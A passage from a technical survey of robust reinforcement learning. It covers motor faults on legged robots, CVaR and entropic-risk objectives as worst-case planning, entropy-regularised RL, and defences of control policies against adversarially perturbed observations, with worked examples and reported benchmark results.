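After retraining, the three successful agents chose the largest or smallest possible action much more often. Among 20 agents without this retraining, those that often chose these extremes were also harder to attack. But a controller that keeps switching between extremes wears out machinery, so this defence may be unsuitable for a physical robot.

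### Weak and dead motors on real robots

Recent hardware tests have concentrated on failing motors. A weakened motor delivers a fraction k of the torque the policy outputs. If actions are torques, the noisy model covers this case, since a motor at 80% strength corresponds to α = 0.2 with an adversary that chooses zero torque. But a dead motor requires α = 1. Because one α applies to the whole action, the adversary would then control every joint, which would make training against the worst case pointless.

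Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, 2026) instead trained a four-legged robot on simulated power failures that started at random times. During training, the critic received a list of the failed joints, but the policy had to infer the fault from recent sensor readings and its own past actions. The policy could also change the pace of the robot's steps, because a heavy robot cannot make up for a weak leg with quick movements. They tested the policy on uneven ground in simulation and on a real 68 kg robot on flat ground, including cases where a joint lost all its torque while the robot was moving. The faults on the real robot were of the kind the policy had trained on, so the tests do not show how it would cope with an adversary.

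*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) also includes hardware tests in which one leg fails, or both hind legs fail and the robot has to drag its body. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained a separate network to estimate each joint's remaining strength, so the policy can shift effort to the healthy ones. They evaluated it under simulated degradation.

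Delays are harder to fit into these models. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) states that a lag between command and torque is common in real legged robots. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains against errors that scale each action by a fixed factor, and notes that its method cannot be applied directly to delays or to motors that reach their limits.

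A budget on added perturbations can cover some delays. If each command arrives one step late, the robot carries out its previous action, which is within the budget if actions change by at most ε per step. When a controller switches between extreme actions, the change exceeds any reasonable ε. This switching protected the agents of Lee and colleagues from targeted attacks, but it could therefore make them more vulnerable to a slow motor.

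## Why do risk-averse and entropy-regularised objectives give some robustness?

Domain randomisation, learned opponents and takeovers all disturb the agent while it trains. Risk-averse and entropy-regularised objectives give some robustness without changing the training environment. Designers use risk-averse objectives such as CVaR to limit losses from bad luck, and entropy bonuses, which reward an agent for acting at random, mainly to make it explore. Using either is equivalent to optimising for the worst case over some uncertainty set, even though the designer never specified that set. How much protection the objective gives depends on what the set contains.

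### CVaR as a worst case

At the nominal fall probability of 0.05, an average of 5 in 100 crossings of the ledge end in a fall. The worst 25 crossings are then the 5 falls and 20 safe crossings, with an average return of (5 × (−20) + 20 × 10)/25 = 4. This is also the short route's expected return when the fall probability is 0.20, four times its nominal value.

The agreement holds at every level. CVaR at level α is the lowest expected return when an opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α:

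CVaR_α(G) = min over q of E_q[G], with q ≤ P₀/α for every outcome.

The opponent does the most damage by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes to this limit until they add up to 1. Only the worst fraction α of outcomes then remains, each with 1/α times its original probability, so the expected return is their average. On the ledge, the agent goes round once α falls below 0.375, because the opponent can then raise the probability of a fall above 0.133, the value at which the two routes have equal expected returns.

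### One budget for the whole trajectory

A longer task gives the opponent many transitions to tamper with. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let it multiply the transition probability at step t by a factor δ_t, as long as the product along every trajectory stays within an error budget η:

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

They proved that the worst expected return under this budget equals the CVaR of the total return at level 1/η. An opponent that uses its whole budget on one step has none left for the other steps.

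Suppose the agent on the ledge now wears a rope. It falls only if the rock crumbles and the rope then snaps, each with probability 0.1.

| Opponent's limit | Probability of a fall | Value of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.01 | 9.7 |
| Factor of 4 over the whole crossing | 0.04 | 8.8 |
| Factor of 4 at each step | 0.16 | 5.2 |

The long route has a return of 6, so the agent keeps to the ledge under the shared budget but takes the long route if the opponent gets a fresh factor of 4 at each step. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, showed that the second opponent also corresponds to a risk measure, iterated CVaR, which takes the CVaR over the next state at every step instead of once over the total. Its uncertainty set is rectangular, so the robust Bellman operator solves the problem.

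### Planning for CVaR

When the opponent has one budget for all steps, its options at each step depend on how much it has already used. Chow and colleagues therefore added the current risk level to the state and proposed a form of value iteration that updates this level after every transition. They claimed that this algorithm finds the best policy for every starting level at once, and several later methods built on it.

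Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved the claim in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The decomposition gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy, but it can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

The original ledge, without the rope, shows why. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to the gorge or onto an easy road worth 8, and the designer wants the best average over the worst half of outcomes. If the agent takes the ledge, the worst 500 of 1,000 trips are 25 falls and 475 trips on the easy road, which average 6.6. If it goes round the gorge, the worst half averages 6. Choosing between the two at random gives an average between 6 and 6.6, so the agent can do no better than 6.6.

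The planning equation returns 7.25. It lets the opponent choose what share of the worst half comes from the gorge, then lets the agent choose its route in response. The agent takes the ledge if the share is above 0.375 and goes round if it is below. The opponent's best choice is exactly 0.375, which gives 0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 8 = 7.25. A real policy must choose a route before the opponent picks the share, so it cannot earn this much. The two routes also tie at 0.375, so the planner may send the agent the long way round and get 6. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to this difference between a policy's computed value and its actual CVaR, which it calls the CVaR evaluation gap.

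Hau and colleagues note that a different method avoids the problem by adding the reward collected so far, rather than the risk level, to the state. But this total can take a continuous range of values, so planning takes a lot of computation.

### Model errors that depend on the action

A designer may want protection from both bad luck and a wrong simulator. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) studies the worst CVaR over an uncertainty set in which probabilities may grow by a factor of up to K. If K is the same everywhere, the problem reduces to ordinary CVaR at level α/K. For example, if the real fall probability may be up to twice the simulated one, the worst half of outcomes on the short route can average as little as 4, which equals the CVaR at level 0.25 in the simulator.

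This rule is exact for a single decision, or if K limits the whole trajectory. But Ni and Lai define the limit separately for each state and action, so errors can compound. With K = 4 and α = 1, the roped ledge is worth 5.2, whereas CVaR at 0.25 gives 8.8.

The error often also depends on what the agent does. A simulator may be accurate for slow walking but poor for jumping, so the factor should be larger for jumps. Ni and Lai point out that no single CVaR level can represent this, and they introduce a risk measure, NCVaR, with a separate factor for each state and action. Their value iteration for NCVaR has the same form as that of Chow and colleagues. NCVaR is ordinary CVaR when every factor is 1, so the counterexample of Hau and colleagues applies to it as well.

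### Entropic risk

CVaR sets a hard limit on the opponent. The entropic risk measure lets it make any change to the probabilities of possible outcomes but charges it for the size of the change. Written for returns, with a risk parameter β > 0, it is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)].

The exponential gives low returns extra weight, and more so as β grows. The dual form is

min over q of { E_q[G] + (1/β) KL(q‖P₀) },

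where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal law. The table applies it to the short route.

| β | Fall probability the opponent chooses | Expected return | Charge | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | −5.4 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

The long route has an entropic value of 6 at any β because its return is certain. The agent therefore takes the ledge at β = 0.05 and the long route at β = 0.1. Its choice changes at about β = 0.064.

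Osogami proved the corresponding result for Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps. An agent that optimises the entropic risk of its total cost behaves like a robust agent whose opponent may alter every transition law but incurs a KL divergence penalty at each step. The published formula multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter, whereas the standard dual divides by it. The table uses the standard form, the only one of the two that makes the agent risk-neutral as the parameter goes to zero.

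Entropic risk is easier to plan with than CVaR because applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it to the total. But the effect of β depends on the units of the reward. If someone doubles every payoff in the ledge example, the short route's entropic value at β = 0.05 becomes 6.6 and the long route's becomes 12, so the agent switches to the long route even though the gorge is the same. CVaR would still rank the routes as it did before the doubling.

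A related measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), replaces the penalty on the divergence with a hard limit of −log α, where α is the risk level. The short route has a value of 4 under EVaR at a level of about 0.87 and under CVaR at 0.25, so the same level gives very different degrees of caution in the two measures.

### Entropy bonuses and changed rewards

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, of which SAC is the best-known example, maximises

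E[ Σ r(s,a) + τ H(π(·|s)) ],

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), and the temperature τ sets its weight. The entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and log A if it picks among A actions with equal probability. Practitioners had long observed that such agents cope well with disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove it, with τ = 1 throughout the analysis.

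Their first theorem concerns errors in the reward. It assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. An opponent may replace r with any reward r̃ that satisfies

E_π[ Σ_t log Σₐ exp(r(s_t,a) − r̃(s_t,a)) ] ≤ ε.

Up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best, the lowest expected return over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective.

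On the ledge, the two routes have expected rewards of 8.5 and 6, and at τ = 1 the agent takes the short one 92% of the time. The smallest ε at which the set contains the original rewards is log 2. The opponent's best move is then to lower the short route's reward by 0.61 and raise the long route's by 1.89, so that both have an expected reward of 7.89 and the agent gains nothing by favouring either. With this ε, the opponent can lower one reward only if it raises the other. A random policy protects against this because it never relies entirely on one route.

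### Entropy bonuses and changed dynamics

The second theorem covers the transition law. It requires positive rewards and next states with finite entropy. It does not apply to an agent trained on the reward the designer cares about. The agent must train on a pessimistic version of it,

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a),

where T is the length of the episode and the last term is the entropy of the next state. For every policy π, the theorem gives a lower bound:

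min over P in the set of J(π; P, r) ≥ T × exp( J(π; P₀, r̄) ),

where J is the maximum-entropy objective. The logarithm makes very low rewards costly, as in other risk-averse objectives. The entropy term draws the agent to states with unpredictable outcomes, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an opponent to exploit. On the ledge, it favours the short route, since only that route has an uncertain outcome. Computing it also requires knowledge of the dynamics, unless every state is equally unpredictable, in which case it is a constant.

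The set contains every law P for which the sum over time steps of

log Σₐ Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a)/P(s′|s,a)

averages no more than ε. The sum is large if P makes a transition rare that was common in training, and infinite if P rules one out. The opponent can spread its budget over many states or concentrate it on a few. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine show that ε is T times the average entropy of the policy and the next state combined, so a more random policy has a larger budget.

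Read literally, these formulas usually give a set that excludes the dynamics on which the agent trained. If there are A actions and S next states, all of them possible, the unperturbed dynamics already use T log(SA) of the budget, and the budget is that large only if the policy and the dynamics are both uniformly random. The theorem is better evidence that entropy and robustness are connected than of how robust a given agent is. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set differs from the usual KL balls and that maximum-entropy agents may not be robust over those.

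### Experiments with entropy

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal and was then tested with an obstacle added. The agent trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. SAC, which uses an entropy bonus, had learned many routes, and some still reached the goal. Adding random noise to a standard policy does not give the same robustness. In a navigation task, noise got the standard policy past a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with a high penalty. The maximum-entropy policy acted more predictably near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

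A harder test used a search procedure to find the worst position for the hole in a peg-insertion task. Both agents almost always succeeded when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and both failed at larger distances.

Eysenbach and Levine also used the changed-mass tests on which Tessler and colleagues had evaluated their two action-robust methods. With a large entropy coefficient, the maximum-entropy agent did about as well as both methods or better, over five seeds and 30 episodes per policy. In another experiment, the puck was knocked aside partway through an episode. Agents with different entropy coefficients did equally well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient withstood big shifts. This comparison across coefficients is the clearest evidence that entropy itself causes the effect,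 since the standard agent in the pushing test used a different algorithm, TD3.

The test with altered rewards is weaker evidence of robustness, because the worst reward in the set is r − log π, and its expected total is exactly the objective that a maximum-entropy agent maximises. The agent's success on this reward confirms that training worked, but does not show that the agent can handle mistakes a designer might actually make when writing a reward.

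### Regularisation instead of an opponent

An entropy bonus is a regulariser, a term that depends on the policy and is added to the reward in the objective. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proved that regularising the policy is equivalent to planning for the worst reward in some set. For example, if the vector of reward errors in each state has a Euclidean length of at most ρ_r, the robust value of a policy is its ordinary value with a penalty of ρ_r‖π(·|s)‖ at every step. The length ‖π(·|s)‖ is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that picks between two actions with equal probability, so the penalty favours random choices.

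Errors in the transition law need a second penalty, which depends on the value function. For an error of length at most ρ_P, the full penalty is

ρ_r ‖π(·|s)‖ + γ ρ_P ‖V‖ ‖π(·|s)‖.

An error in the reward reduces the return by the same amount whatever happens next, but the harm from reaching the wrong state depends on the values of the states. An ordinary entropy bonus does not depend on these values, and Derman and colleagues conclude that policy regularisation alone protects only against errors in the reward. They also describe the link that Eysenbach and Levine found between entropy and robustness to changed dynamics as weak and limited to specific uncertainty sets.

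The second penalty reduces the computation needed for robust planning, because the planner no longer has to search for the worst law at every update. On a 5 by 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalties and in 54.8 seconds with a conventional robust method, and the values agreed. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. The specialised algorithms of Ho and colleagues would probably close much of the gap between the two robust methods.

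The uncertainty set behind the formula is cruder than those in the robust planning literature because it does not require the altered probabilities to add up to 1. The penalty therefore grows with ‖V‖ even when every possible next state has the same value, so that no real change in the dynamics can do harm. The convergence proof also requires ρ_P to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. This limit is about 0.022 for the 25-square grid at γ = 0.9, and about 0.0001 for 10,000 states at γ = 0.99.

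In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) extended the method to agents that learn from experience. They proved that a version of Q-learning with both penalties converges. For deep networks, which have no table of all the states, they estimated the value-dependent penalty. They report that the method also worked on simulated physical tasks.

### Generating bad trajectories

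An agent that trains for CVaR learns only from its worst outcomes, so at α = 0.1 it would discard nine out of ten trajectories. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) proposes AD-RRL, which instead generates bad trajectories with a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. Here the data are whole trajectories of states and actions.

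The agent first collects experience in the real task. The diffusion model learns to imitate these trajectories, and a second network learns to predict their return. When generating new trajectories, AD-RRL nudges the states at every denoising step in the direction that lowers the predicted return. The policy then trains on these generated trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

The CVaR dual determines the size of the nudges. Each denoising step i may raise a trajectory's probability by at most a factor η_i, and these factors multiply to 1/α. The opponent in Chow and colleagues' formulation divides its budget over time steps in a similar way. Foffano and colleagues prove that if trajectories stay within a bounded range, small enough nudges make no trajectory more than 1/α times as likely as before.

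They trained agents for 1.5 million steps on five MuJoCo tasks, then tested them with changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. In most tests AD-RRL had higher returns than the baselines, which included domain randomisation, the worst-case method M2TD3, and CPPO, which is PPO with a limit on CVaR. Some of these baselines were weak. On the unmodified Hopper task, for example, M2TD3's return was only 362, while plain PPO's was 2,999.

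PolyGRAD, the diffusion method on which AD-RRL builds, is a better comparison because it differs from AD-RRL only in lacking the nudges. On the unchanged Hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher than AD-RRL (3,347 to 3,280), but its score fell more when the physics changed. On the unchanged Walker, AD-RRL scored 4,358 and PolyGRAD 3,489, a lead of just under two standard errors.

AD-RRL's returns fell in some tasks when the physics changed drastically. Foffano and colleagues suspect this is because the generated trajectories, although difficult, are still plausible under the original physics, so they rarely resemble what happens after such a change.

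### Does the robustness come free?

With these objectives, the designer does not have to build an opponent or specify an uncertainty set. The risk level or temperature determines the set instead, but that set may not include the disturbance the designer is worried about.

CVaR multiplies the simulator's probabilities, so the protection depends on how likely the danger already is in the simulator. The table shows how low α must be before the agent goes round the gorge.

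| Simulated fall probability | The agent goes round if α is below |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.375 |
| 0.01 | 0.075 |
| 0 | never |

An engineer who underestimates the probability of ice by a factor of five needs an α five times smaller to get the same caution. If the simulator has no ice at all, no value of α helps, and neither does entropic risk. A heavier torso makes a MuJoCo robot move in ways that have probability zero in training, as the weaker push does in CartPole, so the dual can't fully explain why risk-averse agents do better when the mass changes.

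Risk aversion can also lower the expected return when the simulator is right. Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that good and bad luck average out if the agent repeats a task many times. Uncertainty about the model is then the only reason for caution, but CVaR does not distinguish it from luck. If the fall probability is known to be 0.05, an agent that makes the trip a thousand times loses an average of 2.5 per trip by going round the gorge. Part of this loss can sometimes be avoided, because several policies can share the best CVaR. Rigter gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest expected return among them.

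An entropy bonus depends only on how random the choice is, so the agent takes the ledge more than half the time at any temperature. When the ledge is icy, the agent's return is between 4 and 5, compared with 6 for always taking the long route. Raising the temperature also lowers the nominal return from 8.5 towards 7.25.

In Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, robustness appeared only at relatively large entropy coefficients, whereas many implementations of SAC adjust the coefficient automatically to reach a preset entropy. Reddi and colleagues' adversarial method also performed much better than SAC under changed physics, which suggests that much more robustness is possible than the entropy bonus provides.

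## Why are perturbed observations a harder problem, and how far does a smoother policy help?

The planning methods and training objectives described so far assume that the agent observes the true state. When a sensor drifts or an attacker alters its readings, the policy acts on a false state, and a planner can no longer choose the action for each state separately.

Suppose the agent at the gorge has a sensor that reads "dry" or "icy". As before, the ledge is worth 8.5 when dry and 4 when icy, and the long route is worth 6. With correct readings, the agent should take the ledge when it is dry and the long route when it is icy. If an adversary swaps the readings, this policy takes the ledge when it is icy, for 4, and the long route when the ledge is dry, for 6. An agent that ignores the sensor and always takes the ledge gets 4 on ice and 8.5 in the dry, and one that always takes the long route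 gets 6 in both. When the readings are swapped, neither does worse than the agent that trusts its sensor, whether the ledge is dry or icy.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this kind of interference as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) for each state s of the observations that an adversary may show the agent in place of s. The agent sees some ŝ from B(s) and draws its action from π(·|ŝ), but the environment transitions from the true state s. B(s) usually contains every observation within a distance ε of s. The adversary chooses ŝ based only on the current state, using a rule that does not change over time.

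For a fixed policy, the return under the worst adversary obeys

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ].

This update is a contraction for the same reason as the robust Bellman operator, so repeating it converges from any starting guess. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP, in which the policy is part of the environment and the adversary's action is the observation it shows the policy. A worst adversary therefore always exists, and it can be deterministic.

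Finding the best policy is harder because the action probabilities for an observation ŝ apply in every true state that the adversary can disguise as ŝ. Changing them to help in one of these states may do harm in another.

### A task with no best policy

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with three states. In each state, the agent can stay or move on, from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and 1 for every step it stays in state 2 or 3. The adversary can show any state in place of any other, and γ is 0.99. (The paper's printed list of transitions contains errors. This version fits the values it reports.)

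The table gives the return under the worst adversary from each starting state.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Without an adversary, the policy in the top row is optimal and earns 100 from every state. The adversary defeats this policy by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, so the agent stays, and state 1 when it is in any other state, so the agent moves. Every other deterministic policy that reacts to its observations fails in the same way.

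The adversary cannot exploit a coin-toss policy, because the agent behaves the same whatever it observes. This policy does better than every deterministic policy from state 1, but worse than always staying from states 2 and 3. The theorem is therefore that no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every state. Zhang and colleagues do not consider the policy in the last row, which moves only rarely and does better than the coin toss from all three states.

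No policy in this task is best from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay no matter which state it observes, because the adversary can show it any state when the agent is in those states. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1.

A designer can still define a best policy by fixing the probability of each starting state. The theorem also covers only policies that choose actions from the current observation alone, and an agent that remembers earlier observations may do better.

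### Robust MDPs and partial observability

In a robust MDP, the agent always observes the true state, so Zhang and colleagues consider that model better suited to changes in physical properties such as mass or length.

The SA-MDP adversary, unlike one that takes over the agent's actions, can only make the agent act as its policy would for some observation in B(s). Its power therefore depends on how much the policy varies within that set.

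A partially observable MDP, the standard model of imperfect sensors, gives each wrong reading a fixed probability. Suppose the sensor at the gorge is wrong 10% of the time, and dry and icy conditions are equally likely. After a "dry" reading, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.05, so the agent should trust the sensor. An adversary instead picks the reading that most harms the agent's particular policy, which no fixed error rate can represent.

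### How much return can a perturbation cost?

If the action probabilities barely change within B(s), the adversary should have little influence. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from any state:

nominal return − return under the worst adversary ≤ α × D,

where D is the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), and

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × max |r|.

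With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.01. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one term. Restoring it makes α exactly 20,000, a difference too small to matter in practice.

A tighter proof would not help much, because in some tasks a small change in the agent's actions does greatly reduce its return. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and −1 per step from then on. If the adversary can raise the probability of a wrong action at each step from 0 to 0.01, the expected return falls from 100 to about −0.5.

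Most tasks allow some recovery, so the actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. An agent that switches between two equally good actions loses nothing, even though D is 1. A policy that ignores its observations has a D of 0 and is robust, but it is rarely useful. The bound gives a reason to penalise changes in the action distribution, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of the trained agent.

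### From total variation to a training penalty

Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, using the inequality

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

For continuous actions, their PPO policy draws from a Gaussian distribution. A network outputs the mean μ(s), while the covariance Σ is the same in every state. The terms of the divergence that compare the two spreads then cancel, which leaves

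KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

For a single action with a standard deviation of 0.5, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02. The total variation is then at most 0.1, and is actually about 0.08. At γ = 0.99, the bound becomes uninformative at shifts well below this one.

The penalty must be adapted for DDPG and DQN because their policies are deterministic. Two different DDPG actions have a total variation of 1 however close they are, so Zhang and colleagues imagine adding a little Gaussian noise to each. For small shifts, the total variation is then proportional to the distance between the actions, and the penalty uses that distance. For DQN, the total variation is 0 if the preferred action a* stays the same and 1 if it changes. The penalty therefore falls as the Q-value of a* rises further above those of the other actions, until the gap reaches a small margin c.

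| Method | Penalty for one state s |
|---|---|
| SA-PPO | max over ŝ of ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) |
| SA-DDPG | a constant times max over ŝ of the distance between π(ŝ) and π(s) |
| SA-DQN | max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*), or −c if that is larger |

In each case, the algorithm sums the penalty over sampled states, multiplies it by a weight κ and adds it to the usual training loss. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG add it to the policy's loss and train the value estimates as usual. The budget starts at zero and grows during training. The sum covers only states that the agent visits, but the bound depends on the worst of all states, so a low penalty does not imply a small D.

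### Finding the worst observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over ŝ that the algorithm must estimate at every update. For PPO and DDPG, ordinary gradient ascent can't start from ŝ = s. The penalty there compares the policy's output with itself, so it is at its minimum and its gradient gives no direction to follow. One solution is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise that moves ŝ away from s. If a step takes ŝ outside B(s), the algorithm moves it back in. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. SA-DQN doesn't have this problem and can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which works the same way without the noise. Any of these searches may miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too low.

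The alternative, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on the maximum. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Reducing the upper limit also limits the true maximum, but the intervals can be much wider than the true ranges. If two units both equal an input between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter relaxation that tracks some of the dependencies between units. On one graphics card, training for an Atari game took about 15 hours with plain DQN, 40 with the gradient search and 50 with the relaxation.

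### Returns under attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked the MuJoCo agents in five ways, and the table gives average returns under the most damaging attack. Two of the attacks were new. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the action distribution the most. Robust Sarsa trains a separate estimate of Q for the finished policy, then looks for an observation that leads to a low-value action.

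| Task | Budget | Standard | Penalty, Langevin | Penalty, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PPO* | | | | |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 734 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| *DDPG* | | | | |
| Ant | 0.2 | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
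| Walker2d | 0.05 | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |

The penalty helped on every task, but SA-PPO with Langevin steps still lost less than a tenth of its nominal return on Humanoid and about 60% on Hopper under attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated training at least 15 times per task for PPO and 11 times for DDPG to check that these were not lucky runs, and the medians and quartiles also showed the improvement under attack.

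Training on attacked observations was not an effective substitute for the penalty. PPO agents attacked at half of all training steps scored below 100 under attack on all three tasks, because they had hardly learned the tasks.

The Hopper results also expose a weakness of the penalty, since small changes in the action can evidently still do harm. SA-PPO with Langevin steps scored 2,997 under MAD, which maximises the quantity that the penalty reduces, but 1,403 under Robust Sarsa, which looks for harmful actions instead of merely different ones.

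The Atari experiments allowed perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel and used the PGD attack, which pushes the network towards any action other than its preferred one. The choice of solver mattered more here. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 20,402 under attack when trained with the gradient search and 44,732 when trained with the relaxation. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 50 did not reduce the relaxation-trained agent's score further.

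### RADIAL-RL and harmful changes of action

SA-DQN's penalty does not take into account how much worse the alternative action is. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, correct this with RADIAL-RL, whose total loss is

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × adversarial loss.

For DQN, interval bound propagation gives a lowest and highest value of Q for each action over all allowed observations. Suppose the agent takes action a, and let the shortfall of an alternative y be Q(s,a) − Q(s,y), where s is the true state. The overlap between a and y is the amount by which y's highest value, plus a safety margin of half the shortfall, exceeds a's lowest value. The adversarial loss weights each overlap by the shortfall and adds up the results. Alternatives with Q(s,y) ≥ Q(s,a) get zero weight.

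Suppose the network's estimates for the ledge and the long route are 8.5 and 6, and perturbations can move each by up to 1.5. The long route's highest value is then 7.5 and the ledge's lowest is 7. With a margin of 1.25, the overlap is 1.75, and multiplying it by the shortfall of 2.5 gives a loss of about 4.4. If the ledge's estimate were only 6.1, the overlap would rise to 2.95, but the loss would fall to about 0.3 because the shortfall from a wrong choice would be only 0.1. SA-DQN's penalty, computed from the same intervals, would be 0.5 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, so it would penalize the less harmful mistake more heavily.

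This approach does not work for continuous actions, so RADIAL-PPO minimises an upper bound on the PPO loss under perturbation. The bound uses the lowest probability the policy could assign to actions that turned out better than expected, and the highest it could assign to those that turned out worse. This lets the policy change with the observation as long as good actions stay likely and bad ones unlikely.

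On Atari, RADIAL-DQN improved most over SA-DQN at perturbation budgets larger than the 1/255 used in training. At 5/255, it scored 23,820 on RoadRunner, compared with 3,350 for SA-DQN. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, RADIAL-DQN still scored 21 while SA-DQN scored −19.75. The two were close on BankHeist and Freeway. Training RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

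Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL-PPO on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They perturbed observations by up to 5/255 and drew test levels from each game's full range instead of the 200 used in training. RADIAL-PPO scored 25.8 on Fruitbot, compared with 8.5 for standard PPO, and 6.7 on CoinRun, compared with 3.4. On Jumper the scores were close, at 3.6 and 3.2.

The MuJoCo comparison is less informative because it used only the MAD attack. At a budget of 0.15, RADIAL-PPO scored higher than SA-PPO on Walker2d and Hopper and slightly lower on HalfCheetah. The Robust Sarsa attack had lowered SA-PPO's score on Hopper far more than MAD did, and Oikarinen and colleagues do not report RADIAL-PPO's results against it.

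PGD also has limits as a test. Some agents scored slightly higher under attack than without it, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that the attack is weak. The attack makes the agent choose a different action, which is sometimes better.

### CAR-DQN and the consistency assumption

The three-state task has no best policy because the adversary can disguise a state as one with a different optimal action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rules this out by assuming that every observation in B(s) has the same optimal action as s. The ordinary optimal policy then chooses the right action whatever the adversary shows, so it is also the best robust policy from every state.

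The assumption is plausible for Atari, where changing each pixel by 1/255 rarely alters what a player should do. It fails for the sensor at the gorge, and wherever the true state is close to a point where the optimal action changes. Such points usually form a surface, and the volume of states within ε of a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε. Li and colleagues argue that these states are rare, but their estimate of the volume, of order ε^d for a state with d components, is too small for a surface.

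Rare states can also matter a great deal. Suppose a car should brake once it is 20 metres from an obstacle, and its distance sensor may be off by 1 metre. The assumption fails only between 19 and 21 metres, but the car passes through that stretch on every approach.

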